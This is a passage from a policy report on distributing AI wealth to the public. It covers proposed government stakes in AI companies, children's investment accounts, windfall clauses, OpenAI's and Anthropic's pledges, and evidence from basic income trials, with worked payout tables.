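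Trump's officials disagreed about what form the public's share should take. Munis reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, preferred to put the shares into children's investment accounts. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that Altman at first imagined a mix of the two. The administration had already dropped a general plan for a sovereign wealth fund in 2025.

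On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as early. Morin writes that the stake would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, and that OpenAI expected the other leading American developers to give up similar stakes. Four days later Trump said that AI companies would make a "contribution" to the country. When reporters asked what he meant, he told Bessent "You know what I'm talking about" and declined to explain, according to Chow's *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (2026).

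Neither side appears to have announced a deal since. One reason may be that no legal mechanism existed for giving citizens a stake, as Stan (2026) wrote in June in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. A company can give shares away, but the Constitution lets the Treasury spend money only with Congress's authorization, so Trump could not pay citizens from the shares on his own. In October Anthropic announced a fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. But Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company would wholly own the fund, so the public would hold none of the shares.

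### What the stakes would pay

Morin gives OpenAI's value as $852 billion, from its funding round in March. Anthropic listed in November at $1.5 trillion, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, put its shares about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, which makes the company worth around $2.2 trillion. SpaceX was worth about $1.73 trillion in late November. With 342 million Americans and a payout rate of 5%, the stakes would pay:

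| Public stake | Value of the stake | Paid out per year | Per American per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $238 billion | $12 billion | $35 |
| 50% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $2.4 trillion | $119 billion | $348 |
| 50% of the sector, on Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |

The offer that drew headlines in July would therefore pay each American about 50 cents a month. For 5% of OpenAI to pay everyone $1,000 a year, the company would have to be worth $137 trillion, more than four times US GDP. Even the Sanders bill, the most radical proposal in Congress, would pay about $1,000 a year, one-twelfth of a basic income of $1,000 a month. A fund that paid out 5% a year would need $63.6 trillion to provide that basic income to every adult, slightly more than Mills's $60 trillion figure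 for the value of all US companies in 2025.

Supporters of public stakes can fairly object to using today's prices, since they want the public to own the companies before they grow. If AI companies became ten times as valuable, a public stake of half the sector would pay people about $10,200 a year each, close to a basic income, while a 5% stake in the three companies would pay $348. Even after such growth, a small stake would not replace wages, though a large one might. But today's share prices already reflect the growth investors hope for, so a tenfold rise would mean that AI had done far better than they now expect.

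### Accounts in each person's name

Bessent prefers an approach without a central fund. In 2025 Congress created investment accounts for children, called Trump Accounts, which opened on 4 July 2026. The government deposits $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and other children under 18 with a Social Security number can have an account without the deposit. According to Sidar's *Every citizen a shareholder*, the money goes into an index fund that owns a small piece of each of 500 of America's biggest companies. By October the White House counted nearly 70 million accounts. The government had opened most of them automatically, but parents must still verify their identity and claim them.

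A $1,000 deposit grows slowly. US shares have returned very roughly 7% a year after inflation over the past century, and at that rate money doubles about every ten years. The table shows the balance in today's money and how much a 5% payout would provide. In the last row, returns match GDP growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

| Yearly return after inflation | Balance at 18 | Yearly income at 18 | Balance at 30 | Yearly income at 30 |
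|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,400 | $120 | $4,300 | $216 |
| 7% | $3,400 | $169 | $7,600 | $381 |
| 15% | $12,400 | $619 | $66,200 | $3,311 |

At 7% annual growth, an untouched account would hold about $81,000 when its owner turned 65, enough to pay $340 a month. But the first owners will not turn 65 until 2090. In 2043, when they turn 18, their accounts would pay $14 a month.

Giving each person $12,000 a year from the age of 18 would take a larger deposit, about $71,000 at birth, assuming the same 7% return and 5% payout. With roughly 3.6 million births a year, this would cost the government about $256 billion annually, or 0.8% of GDP, compared with 9.8% for paying every adult now. Accounts could therefore provide a basic income cheaply, but only for people born after the deposits begin, so someone who loses a job at 45 in 2029 would get nothing from them.

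Accounts can also widen the gaps they are meant to narrow. Families may add up to $5,000 a year. A child whose family adds the full amount every year would have about $170,000 at 18, fifty times as much as a child with only the federal deposit.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving newborns shares in AI companies through these accounts and extending the accounts to adults entering the workforce and workers who could lose their jobs to AI. Hwang describes the proposal for the Korean outlet DigitalToday. Anthropic calls such accounts "pre-distributive", according to Semafor, which means that they hand out assets before the market pays out income, instead of taxing that income afterwards. Including adults would fix the worst gap in the accounts, but each person would receive much less. If OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up a 5% stake, worth about $151 billion in total, each American would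 receive a one-time $443. Congress has not extended the accounts to adults.

Shares in one AI company will soon reach children anyway. On 19 October Musk promised a SpaceX share to every American child, worth about $10.8 billion in total or roughly 1% of his holdings, according to *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026). In late November he and the company doubled this to two shares per child. SpaceX will issue one new share for every active account in December, and Musk will match it in June 2027, when he is free to part with his stock. *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) values the two shares at about $255 per child, or nearly $18 billion in all. SpaceX has not said whether accounts that parents have yet to claim will count as active, so the total could be much lower.

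At a 5% payout, $255 provides $12.75 a year. Musk has since promised every child another share each year, though nobody has said how this would work. If he kept the promise for 18 years and the share price rose by 7% a year, a child born now would have 20 shares worth about $8,600, which would provide $430 a year at the same payout.

The new shares dilute existing SpaceX shareholders by about 0.5%, and Musk bears nearly half of that because he owns about 45% of the company. They hardly affect his control, because the donated shares carry one vote each while another class carries ten. Lin reports that Musk will still control roughly 82% of the votes. Trammell and Ho ranked individual holdings as the form of public ownership that gives citizens the most control over capital. But when their shares carry fewer votes than others, a generation of children can own stock in a company and have almost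 no say in how it is run, which would matter if workers lost the power to strike.

### Companies that make no profit

Many of the most valuable AI companies lose money, so they have no profits to pay out. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and that xAI lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies kept losing money, he said the public could not lose, because it would get the shares for nothing.

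That addresses the risk but not where the cheques would come from. If companies worth $14 trillion paid 5% of their value as dividends, the total would be $700 billion, because they would have to pay private shareholders at the same rate as the public fund. This is more than a third of the US profits ITEP counted for 706 of the largest corporations in 2025.

The fund could sell shares instead. Selling 5% of its holdings each year would reduce a 50% stake to about 30% after ten years, though the fund would keep its value if share prices rose by at least 5% a year. It would also have to find buyers for $350 billion of stock a year. Anthropic's listing in November, the largest ever, sold about $81 billion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Buyers might absorb four such sales a year, but probably only at lower prices.

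A fund that delays its payments avoids this problem. Norway put money into its fund for years before it became a major part of the budget. An AI fund could likewise take shares now and start paying out only when the companies earn profits or when wages fall. Until then it would provide nothing, so the government would need another source of money for early job losses.

### Whether Congress could take the shares

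The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. Sanders's bill calls its transfer of shares a tax, and courts have very rarely treated a tax as a taking. But this tax would be collected in shares instead of money. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not take part of raisin growers' crops without paying them. Opponents would argue that the same rule applies to shares. Congress could let companies pay in cash instead, as Mills would. That might help in court, but hardly any company could raise half its value in cash.

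The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, except income taxes, among the states by population. If a tax on shares counts as direct, it would be unworkable, because two states with equal populations would owe the same amount even if nearly all the AI shareholders lived in one of them. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on the undistributed foreign profits of American-owned companies, but said it was not ruling on wealth taxes. Four of the nine justices doubted that Congress could tax gains that owners had not yet received.

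Supporters can answer that the company, not its shareholders, would pay the tax. In 1911 the Court accepted a tax on doing business as a corporation without requiring Congress to divide it among the states. The present Court might not extend that ruling to a tax of half a company's stock. A voluntary transfer, such as the one OpenAI discussed, avoids both difficulties, but it leaves the company to decide how much the public gets.

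Companies might also leave the country before such a tax took effect. Mills accepts this risk and suggests an exit charge, like the one on rich Americans who renounce citizenship, and an international agreement similar to the global minimum tax on corporate profits. He would tax private companies too, though they are hard to value, because listed companies could otherwise go private to avoid the tax.

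### A government that owns what it regulates

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. But the government may also have to delay a dangerous model or break up a monopoly. If a public fund held $7 trillion in AI shares, a safety rule that lowered their price by 10% would cost the fund $700 billion and cut everyone's yearly cheque by about $100, so voters might resist the rule.

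This conflict already exists in a weaker form, because the government collects up to 21% of corporate profits in tax and so gains when companies do well. But the corporate tax covers every company, while a stake in three or four developers would give officials a reason to protect those firms from new competitors. Norway reduces the problem by investing only abroad, in companies regulated mostly by other governments. An American fund could not do this and still own the leading AI companies, but it could hold non-voting shares or invest in the whole stock market, as the index funds in children's accounts nearly do.

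Sanders, by contrast, wants his commission to use its votes to restrain the companies, and he has said that the public must be able to slow AI down. But the commission would also manage the fund that pays the dividend, so blocking a profitable but dangerous product would reduce that dividend.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objects to government ownership in any form. Ma quotes his warning that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". He fears that officials with control of AI systems could watch citizens, decide what they read, and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. The danger would be greatest if most people's income came from the same body that controlled the AI. Sanders's plan is open to this objection because it would give the government half the votes and let the president nominate the commission. A 5% stake without votes would give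 the government almost no new power.

The government can also control AI companies without owning them. Chow reports that in June 2026 the administration used an emergency export order to force Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to its newest models. Keeping the state from owning shares would therefore not be enough to prevent the abuses Sacks fears, and limits on what officials may do with AI would be needed either way. Individual accounts come closest to meeting his objection, because the government would hold neither the shares nor the votes.

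### Falling prices and forced selling

If AI shares crashed, people would lose income, though Sanders is right that taxpayers would lose no money they had put in, since they would have put in none. If the fund fell from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion, the yearly cheque would drop from $1,023 to $512. With a five-year average like Alaska's, the first cheque after the crash would be about $920, and the rest of the drop would come over the next four years. That first year's payout would be 9% of the fund's reduced value, so averaging works only if prices recover.

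Shares in AI companies partly insure the workers who own them against losing their jobs to AI, because the shares are likely to rise most if AI replaces many workers and to do badly if AI disappoints and people keep their jobs. This insurance fails if AI lowers wages but competition among developers keeps their profits low, so a fund that also owns the companies using AI would be safer.

SpaceX's gift has the opposite design. Almazora (2026), in *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test*, notes that parents cannot refuse the shares or sell them for years, so children will hold a large part of their savings in one company. Under Treasury rules from September, donated stock must generally stay in the account for five years or until the childhood period ends, whichever comes first.

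Locks of this kind are used because people who receive shares often sell them quickly. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people, short of cash during severe inflation, sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. Selling can be sensible for someone who needs the money, but if wages disappeared, a person who had sold would have no income left, and the shares would belong to people who were already rich.

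Alaska's Permanent Fund avoids the problem because residents own no shares in it that they could sell. Altman's 2021 essay proposed a similar safeguard for his fund, with courts refusing to enforce any contract that sold or pledged a person's future payments. Congress restricted the sale of actual shares when it settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971. It gave Alaska Natives stock in new regional and village corporations and banned them from selling it for twenty years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it, and most of the corporations have kept it.

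Trump Accounts lock up the money only until the year their owners turn 18. After that, the accounts follow roughly the same rules as an ordinary retirement account, so owners can take the money out early if they pay income tax and usually a 10% penalty. People who lose their jobs to AI would have the strongest reason to do so.

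## Voluntary pledges by companies and founders

Congress would have to pass a law to tax AI profits or take shares in AI companies. A company can promise money to the public without a new law, and the promise costs it least if made early. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of earning $1 trillion a year. Promising to give away 20% of that costs it an expected $20 billion a year and may win it goodwill from staff, customers and governments. Once it is earning $1 trillion, the same promise costs it $200 billion a year, and it has plenty of money to lobby against a tax.

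On the same figures, the winner would gain $200 billion a year by escaping its early promise, so the promise might not hold unless someone outside the company could enforce it.

### The windfall clause

The most detailed proposal for such a promise comes from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggested that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of their profits if those profits become extremely large. They treat yearly pre-tax profit above about 1% of world output as a windfall, so the threshold rises as the world economy grows. They found no company in history that had earned that much.

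Their illustrative scale works like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the slice from 0.1% to 1%, 20% on the slice from 1% to 10%, and 50% on anything higher. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profit, or about $49 each if divided equally among ten billion people.

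World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives these amounts:

| Profit as a share of world output | Yearly profit | Owed under the clause | Share of profit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $120 billion | $0 | 0% |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10% |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18% |
| 20% | $24 trillion | $8.2 trillion | 34% |

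A company with a profit of $200 billion, more than Alphabet made in 2025, would owe $0.8 billion. A basic income of $1,000 a month for American adults would cost $3.18 trillion a year. To owe that much, a single company would need a profit of about $14 trillion, or 43% of US GDP. O'Keefe and colleagues also want the money to benefit the whole world, so Americans would get only part of it.

The 1% bracket is meant mainly to get companies used to paying, and the charities used to handling the money, while the sums are small. Early payments would also make it harder for a company to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

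### Why directors could sign, and why none have

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest. Delaware courts let directors make charitable gifts of a reasonable size, and judges have used the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A gift of a third of profits would look unreasonable by that standard.

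O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors sign it. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected cost is $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but it would be wrong to judge the 2005 decision by that figure.

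They also think the promise would bind the company, because American courts usually enforce promises to charities, especially when a charity has acted on them. But no court has ruled on a windfall clause.

The legal argument gets weaker as AI improves. If a company now had a 10% chance of owing the same $488 billion a year from 2036, the expected cost would be about $170 billion, more than 260 times as much. Directors would struggle to justify spending that much on goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this and called their project time-sensitive.

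In 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether any major AI company would commit to a windfall clause by 2025 (*Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*). The question resolved as "No", and no company appears to have signed one since.

Investors are one obstacle, since they could earn more by backing a rival that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies could pay in shares that rank behind those of new investors. They also consider how companies might evade the clause. A company could move its profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should count the profits of the whole group. It could sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. Their answer is weaker for a company rich enough to outspend its opponents in court or bribe officials, and they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause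 at all.

Another difficulty is that the clause may appeal to companies partly because it protects them from taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues list this as a benefit to signatories, since governments may hesitate to tax or seize a company that has promised to share. One precedent is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo for the first atomic bombs and feared nationalization. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the company's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want the clause to replace taxation and suggest that a well-designed global tax should supersede it. But if a promise of 10% persuaded a legislature not to impose a tax of 30%, the public would be worse off.

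The Windfall Trust, a non-profit organisation, grew out of the idea. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, describes the original aim as a fund in which everyone on Earth would hold a share, started with a small part of the wealth from AI. The trust now also advises governments, and its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* offers them a guide to possible policies. The trust assesses company promises too. When Anthropic published its economic framework in June 2026, the trust's *Brief #14* argued that the company could show whether the document was a "credible commitment or cheap talk" by sharing equity with the public when it listed on the stock market.

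### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

OpenAI once had something similar to a windfall clause. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, but in 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and staff.

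OpenAI reportedly agreed to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would have turned a limit of 100 times into one of more than 600 times within a decade. At the end of 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but it dropped that part of its restructuring plan in May 2025 after objections from outside groups and talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, replacing the capped shares with ordinary ones. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. Microsoft received 27%, worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

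OpenAI presents this as a gain for the public. Its board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), emphasises in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation still controls the company and now has a stake worth about $130 billion, with more to come if the company reaches a set valuation. The money is also available before AGI arrives, whereas the old arrangement paid nothing until investors had reached their caps. Taylor had argued earlier, in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, that the change would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. Altman told staff in May 2025 that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors.

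OpenAI needed capital, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had reserved the right to halve a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues had expected this problem, that investors would be reluctant to accept a limit that rival companies did not impose.

Critics answer that the nonprofit gave up far more than it received. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, notes that it had previously held most of the rights to future profits in a company worth well over $500 billion. He compares the deal to talking a mugger down to half your money. Whether he is right depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that all the investors' caps added up to $300 billion:

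| Total value of OpenAI to its owners | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $200 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is worth less than about $405 billion and worse if it is worth more. The Foundation has therefore gained some protection in case OpenAI disappoints, but has given up most of the money it would have received if AI creates enormous wealth, which is the case the cap was meant for.

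OpenAI dropped the cap before it had made any profit, so the nonprofit never received any money under it. The cap was part of an agreement that the company, its investors and the nonprofit could rewrite. The commitments that survived were largely those that outsiders could defend. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that agreements with the two attorneys general included safety commitments, such as a power for the nonprofit to veto new models. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, more than 60 organisations also joined a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI out of concern over whether assets meant for the public would stay in public use.

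OpenAI and Microsoft also ended another arrangement tied to AGI in April 2026. Under that clause, Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

The OpenAI Foundation does not have to give people cash. It announced an initial $25 billion commitment when OpenAI restructured, and in March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*).

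### Anthropic's money and its founders' shares

In June 2026 Anthropic committed $350 million, of which $200 million goes to a research fund for trials and evaluations of economic policies. The other $150 million pays for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help those organisations use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 host organisations will each get a $10,000 grant and free credits for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so the programme also brings the company new users. According to the framework published with Amodei's June essay, voluntary action cannot replace a government response that holds every company to the same standard.

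The Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October, is much larger. It holds 846.8 million shares, which were worth about $74 billion on 23 November, when Canelakes (2026) examined the company's pledges in *Voluntary, revocable*. By 4 December the share price had risen to about $120, which made the fund worth roughly $100 billion. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, and gives AI's harm to workers as an example of a problem it could address. It has not said when payments will start.

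The fund is the closest thing to a windfall clause that a leading AI developer has adopted, because it is designed to grow with the company. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares, but it can decline to. The baseline is reportedly the offer price of $83, so the first increase could come at about $124.50.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. In its stock market filing, Anthropic describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled on amounts, dates or recipients, and most of their shares are locked up for up to a year after the listing. They could give to charities, their own foundations or donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money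 on.

Employees have pledged about another $23 billion, TechCrunch estimates. Anthropic has promised to match their gifts, giving three shares for each share donated by longer-serving staff and one for each share donated by newer staff. At a share price of $95, the match would add about $53 billion.

Some of the money might have reached the public through taxes anyway. People who donate shares to charity generally owe no capital gains tax on them. If the founders sold $112 billion of shares instead, they could owe the federal government up to $27 billion. But a founder who never sold would owe no capital gains tax, so the pledge could still bring the public much more than the tax system would.

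### The AI Pledge for Humanity

The basic income campaigner Santens wrote The AI Pledge for Humanity for anyone who earns money from AI. Signatories promise to "invest meaningfully" from those earnings in efforts to create an AI dividend, to support cash transfer programmes and to champion a UBI. More than 1,000 people have signed, including Andrew Yang, the Nobel laureate economist Vernon Smith and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

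The pledge is more specific than Anthropic's about the goal, since it commits signatories to permanent, unconditional payments for everybody. But it is much vaguer about money because it sets no amount, so a billionaire could claim to have kept it by giving $1,000 or $500 million.

### The pledges beside the cost of a basic income

The table shows how long each sum would pay every American adult $1,000 a month if the donors spent all of it on that.

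| Pledge | Amount | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research and fellowship money | $350 million | 1 hour |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants for a year | $1 billion | 3 hours |
| OpenAI Foundation's initial commitment | $25 billion | 3 days |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 23 November | $74 billion | 8 days |
| Anthropic founders' 80%, at the offer price | $112 billion | 13 days |
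| OpenAI Foundation's whole stake, October 2025 | $130 billion | 15 days |

The last three add up to $316 billion, enough for 36 days. If their owners kept the capital and paid out 5% a year, each adult would receive about $60 annually. The AI Pledge for Humanity is not in the table because it has no total.

The donors never offered to fund a basic income for one rich country, and doing so would probably be a poor use of the money. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell's finding that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than giving people cash. Donations of this size could transform medical research or help many of the world's poorest people, but they cannot replace wages.

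### Who could hold the donors to their word

| Pledge | Who can enforce it | Who chooses the recipients | If control of the company changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause (unsigned) | The body set up to distribute the money, in court | That body, under agreed rules | The contract should still bind the company |
| OpenAI's cap (2019–2025) | The nonprofit, with state attorneys general overseeing it | The nonprofit | The parties rewrote it |
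| OpenAI Foundation's stake | State attorneys general | The Foundation's board | The Foundation keeps its shares |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | No outside body named so far | Anthropic | New leaders would control the fund |
| Anthropic's $350 million | Only those with signed grants or contracts | Anthropic | New leaders could stop unspent money |
| Anthropic founders' 80% | Nobody | Each founder | The founders keep their shares and can still change their minds |
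| AI Pledge for Humanity | Nobody | Each signatory | No effect |

The OpenAI Foundation's stake is the most secure of the existing pledges, because a charity already owns it and state officials can go to court over how it is used. Its weakness is who controls it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes the Foundation as deeply intertwined with OpenAI. Most of the Foundation's wealth depends on the company's value, so it would lose money if it used its veto to hold back a profitable model.

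Control matters more at Anthropic, because the company owns its fund. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect most of the board. The founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Sataua (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and still help decide how that share votes. The founders could therefore keep the pledge without losing control, which removes one reason to break it.

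Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic's founders lose their special share of the votes if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, and notes that until then the founders and employees together can overrule it. The public has no vote under either arrangement.

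Anthropic could make its fund more secure by giving the shares to an independent charity, though it says it chose a company it owns for the fund because that allows more kinds of giving. The founders could make their pledges legally binding. Founders Pledge, a charity that O'Keefe and colleagues mention, already has technology entrepreneurs sign contracts to donate part of what they earn when they sell their shares.

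## What cash payments have done for the people who received them

OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million handed out in a cash trial in Texas and Illinois, according to University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The money went through OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group that Altman started, and he backed the trial because he thought AI might take people's jobs. The trial measured the effects of a large payment on recipients more closely than any earlier American study, but it took place in an economy full of jobs, so it could not reproduce the situation he had in mind.

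### The trial in Texas and Illinois

The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago, with an average household income of about $29,900. A lottery selected 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month, with no conditions, for three years from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000, the comparison group, got $50 a month. The larger payment added about 40% to household income.

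Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked less. In the paper's January 2026 revision, about 59% of recipients had a job, compared with about 63% of the comparison group. Recipients also worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, from an average of 30 that includes people without jobs. Excluding the payments, their own income fell by about $1,800 a year, or 5%. Their partners seem to have cut their hours by a similar amount. For each extra dollar a household received, it lost about 28 cents of other income, leaving it about 72 cents better off.

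Employment fell by 6.6 percentage points according to employers' records, but by 2.3 points according to participants' own answers. The records miss some contract and informal work. Combining the two sources gives a fall of 4.1 points.

Supporters of cash payments often hope that people will use them to find better jobs, retrain or start businesses. Vivalt and colleagues looked for such gains and found little. Recipients worked less and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their spells without work lengthened by 0.8 months from an average of 7.8 months, but the jobs they held paid no better, and the results rule out a rise of more than 58 cents an hour. They were more interested in starting businesses but did not clearly start more. People in their twenties cut their work the most and may have studied a little more, though the evidence for that is weak.

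J-PAL's *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* reports that recipients spent $310 a month more than the comparison group, mainly on housing, food and cars. Truthout's *Largest Study on Guaranteed Basic Income Proves Transformative for Participants* reports increases of $67 for food, $52 for rent and $50 for transport. Recipients' net worth hardly changed because they both saved and borrowed more. These figures leave about 44 cents of each dollar unexplained, probably because people forget much of their spending when surveyed.

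*Does Income Affect Health* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and access to food, but they faded quickly. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, yet neither their physical health nor their clinical test results improved, and their mental health was no better after the first year. Life satisfaction also improved only briefly. Recipients may have got used to the money. The first year was also during the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have relieved more worry than it did later.

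### Payments that change the reward for working

The Texas and Illinois payments stayed the same whatever people earned. In the US negative income tax experiments, payments shrank as a family's earnings rose. In New Jersey, they fell by 30, 50 or 70 cents for each extra dollar earned, depending on the version. For decades, economists believed these experiments had reduced work only slightly. *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025) argues that they were wrong, at least about couples.

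The original New Jersey analysis had excluded about half of the 1,357 families, including couples who separated. In Manitoba, where Canada ran a similar experiment, the government shut the project down without a final report and left most of the records on paper. Riddell and Riddell collected the missing records by hand, which enlarged the sample by 65% to 821 couples. They left out Gary and Seattle because the families offered payments there differed from the comparison families from the start.

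In Denver, the offer reduced married women's employment and hours by 21% to 22%. In Manitoba and New Jersey, their employment fell by 17% to 26% and their hours by 32% to 36%. Married men worked 6% to 10% less in Denver, Manitoba and the Pennsylvania part of the New Jersey experiment. These effects are larger than the 5% in Texas and Illinois, and much larger for married women. This is probably partly because payments shrank as families earned more, and partly because many wives in the 1970s earned a second income that their families could more easily give up.

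The experiments' finding about divorce had an even greater political effect. Dolan (2026), in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments*, recounts how a reported jump in marital breakups in Seattle and Denver cooled support for the policy in Congress. Riddell and Riddell trace that result entirely to Seattle and find no increase in Denver or Manitoba. Their Manitoba records even show happier marriages. Women offered the payments were 27% more satisfied with the division of housework and took part in more social activities. So some of the time no longer spent on paid work went into things the families valued.

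A negative income tax can also lead people to work more if it replaces a harsher welfare program. An earlier study of single parents, *Welfare versus Work* (Riddell and Riddell, 2021), found that those already on welfare in Denver and Manitoba worked more once they moved to a negative income tax meant to let them keep more of their earnings.

Finland tested the same idea on unemployed people in 2017 and 2018. The government picked 2,000 people at random from those on the minimum unemployment benefit and paid them €560 a month instead, about what they already received after tax. They no longer had to look for work, and they kept the payment if they found a job. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) calculates that an unemployed person who took a job paying €2,000 a month would previously have lost about 66% of the wage to taxes and reduced benefits. The experiment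 cut this to 43%.

The basic income made little difference to how much recipients worked. In the first year, they worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days, and a gap that small could be chance. In the second year the gap grew to 6.6 days, but the government had just tightened the rules for other unemployed people, so it is unclear how much of the increase the basic income caused. Many recipients had little education or had been out of work for a long time, as Verho and colleagues point out, and a better reward for working does not help people whom employers will not hire.

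*Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), by the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela, describes recipients of Finland's basic income as more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain. Fewer than a third of them answered the survey, so contented people may have been more likely to reply. But *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* uses official health records, which do not depend on who answers, and finds that recipients used fewer psychiatric drugs and made fewer visits to primary care for mental health. Most of this effect disappeared after the payments stopped.

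### American city pilots

Dozens of American cities and charities have since run trials. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, count at least 122 trials between 2017 and 2025, which together paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Thirty of them assigned people at random and published results on employment, which rose by 0.8 percentage points on average.

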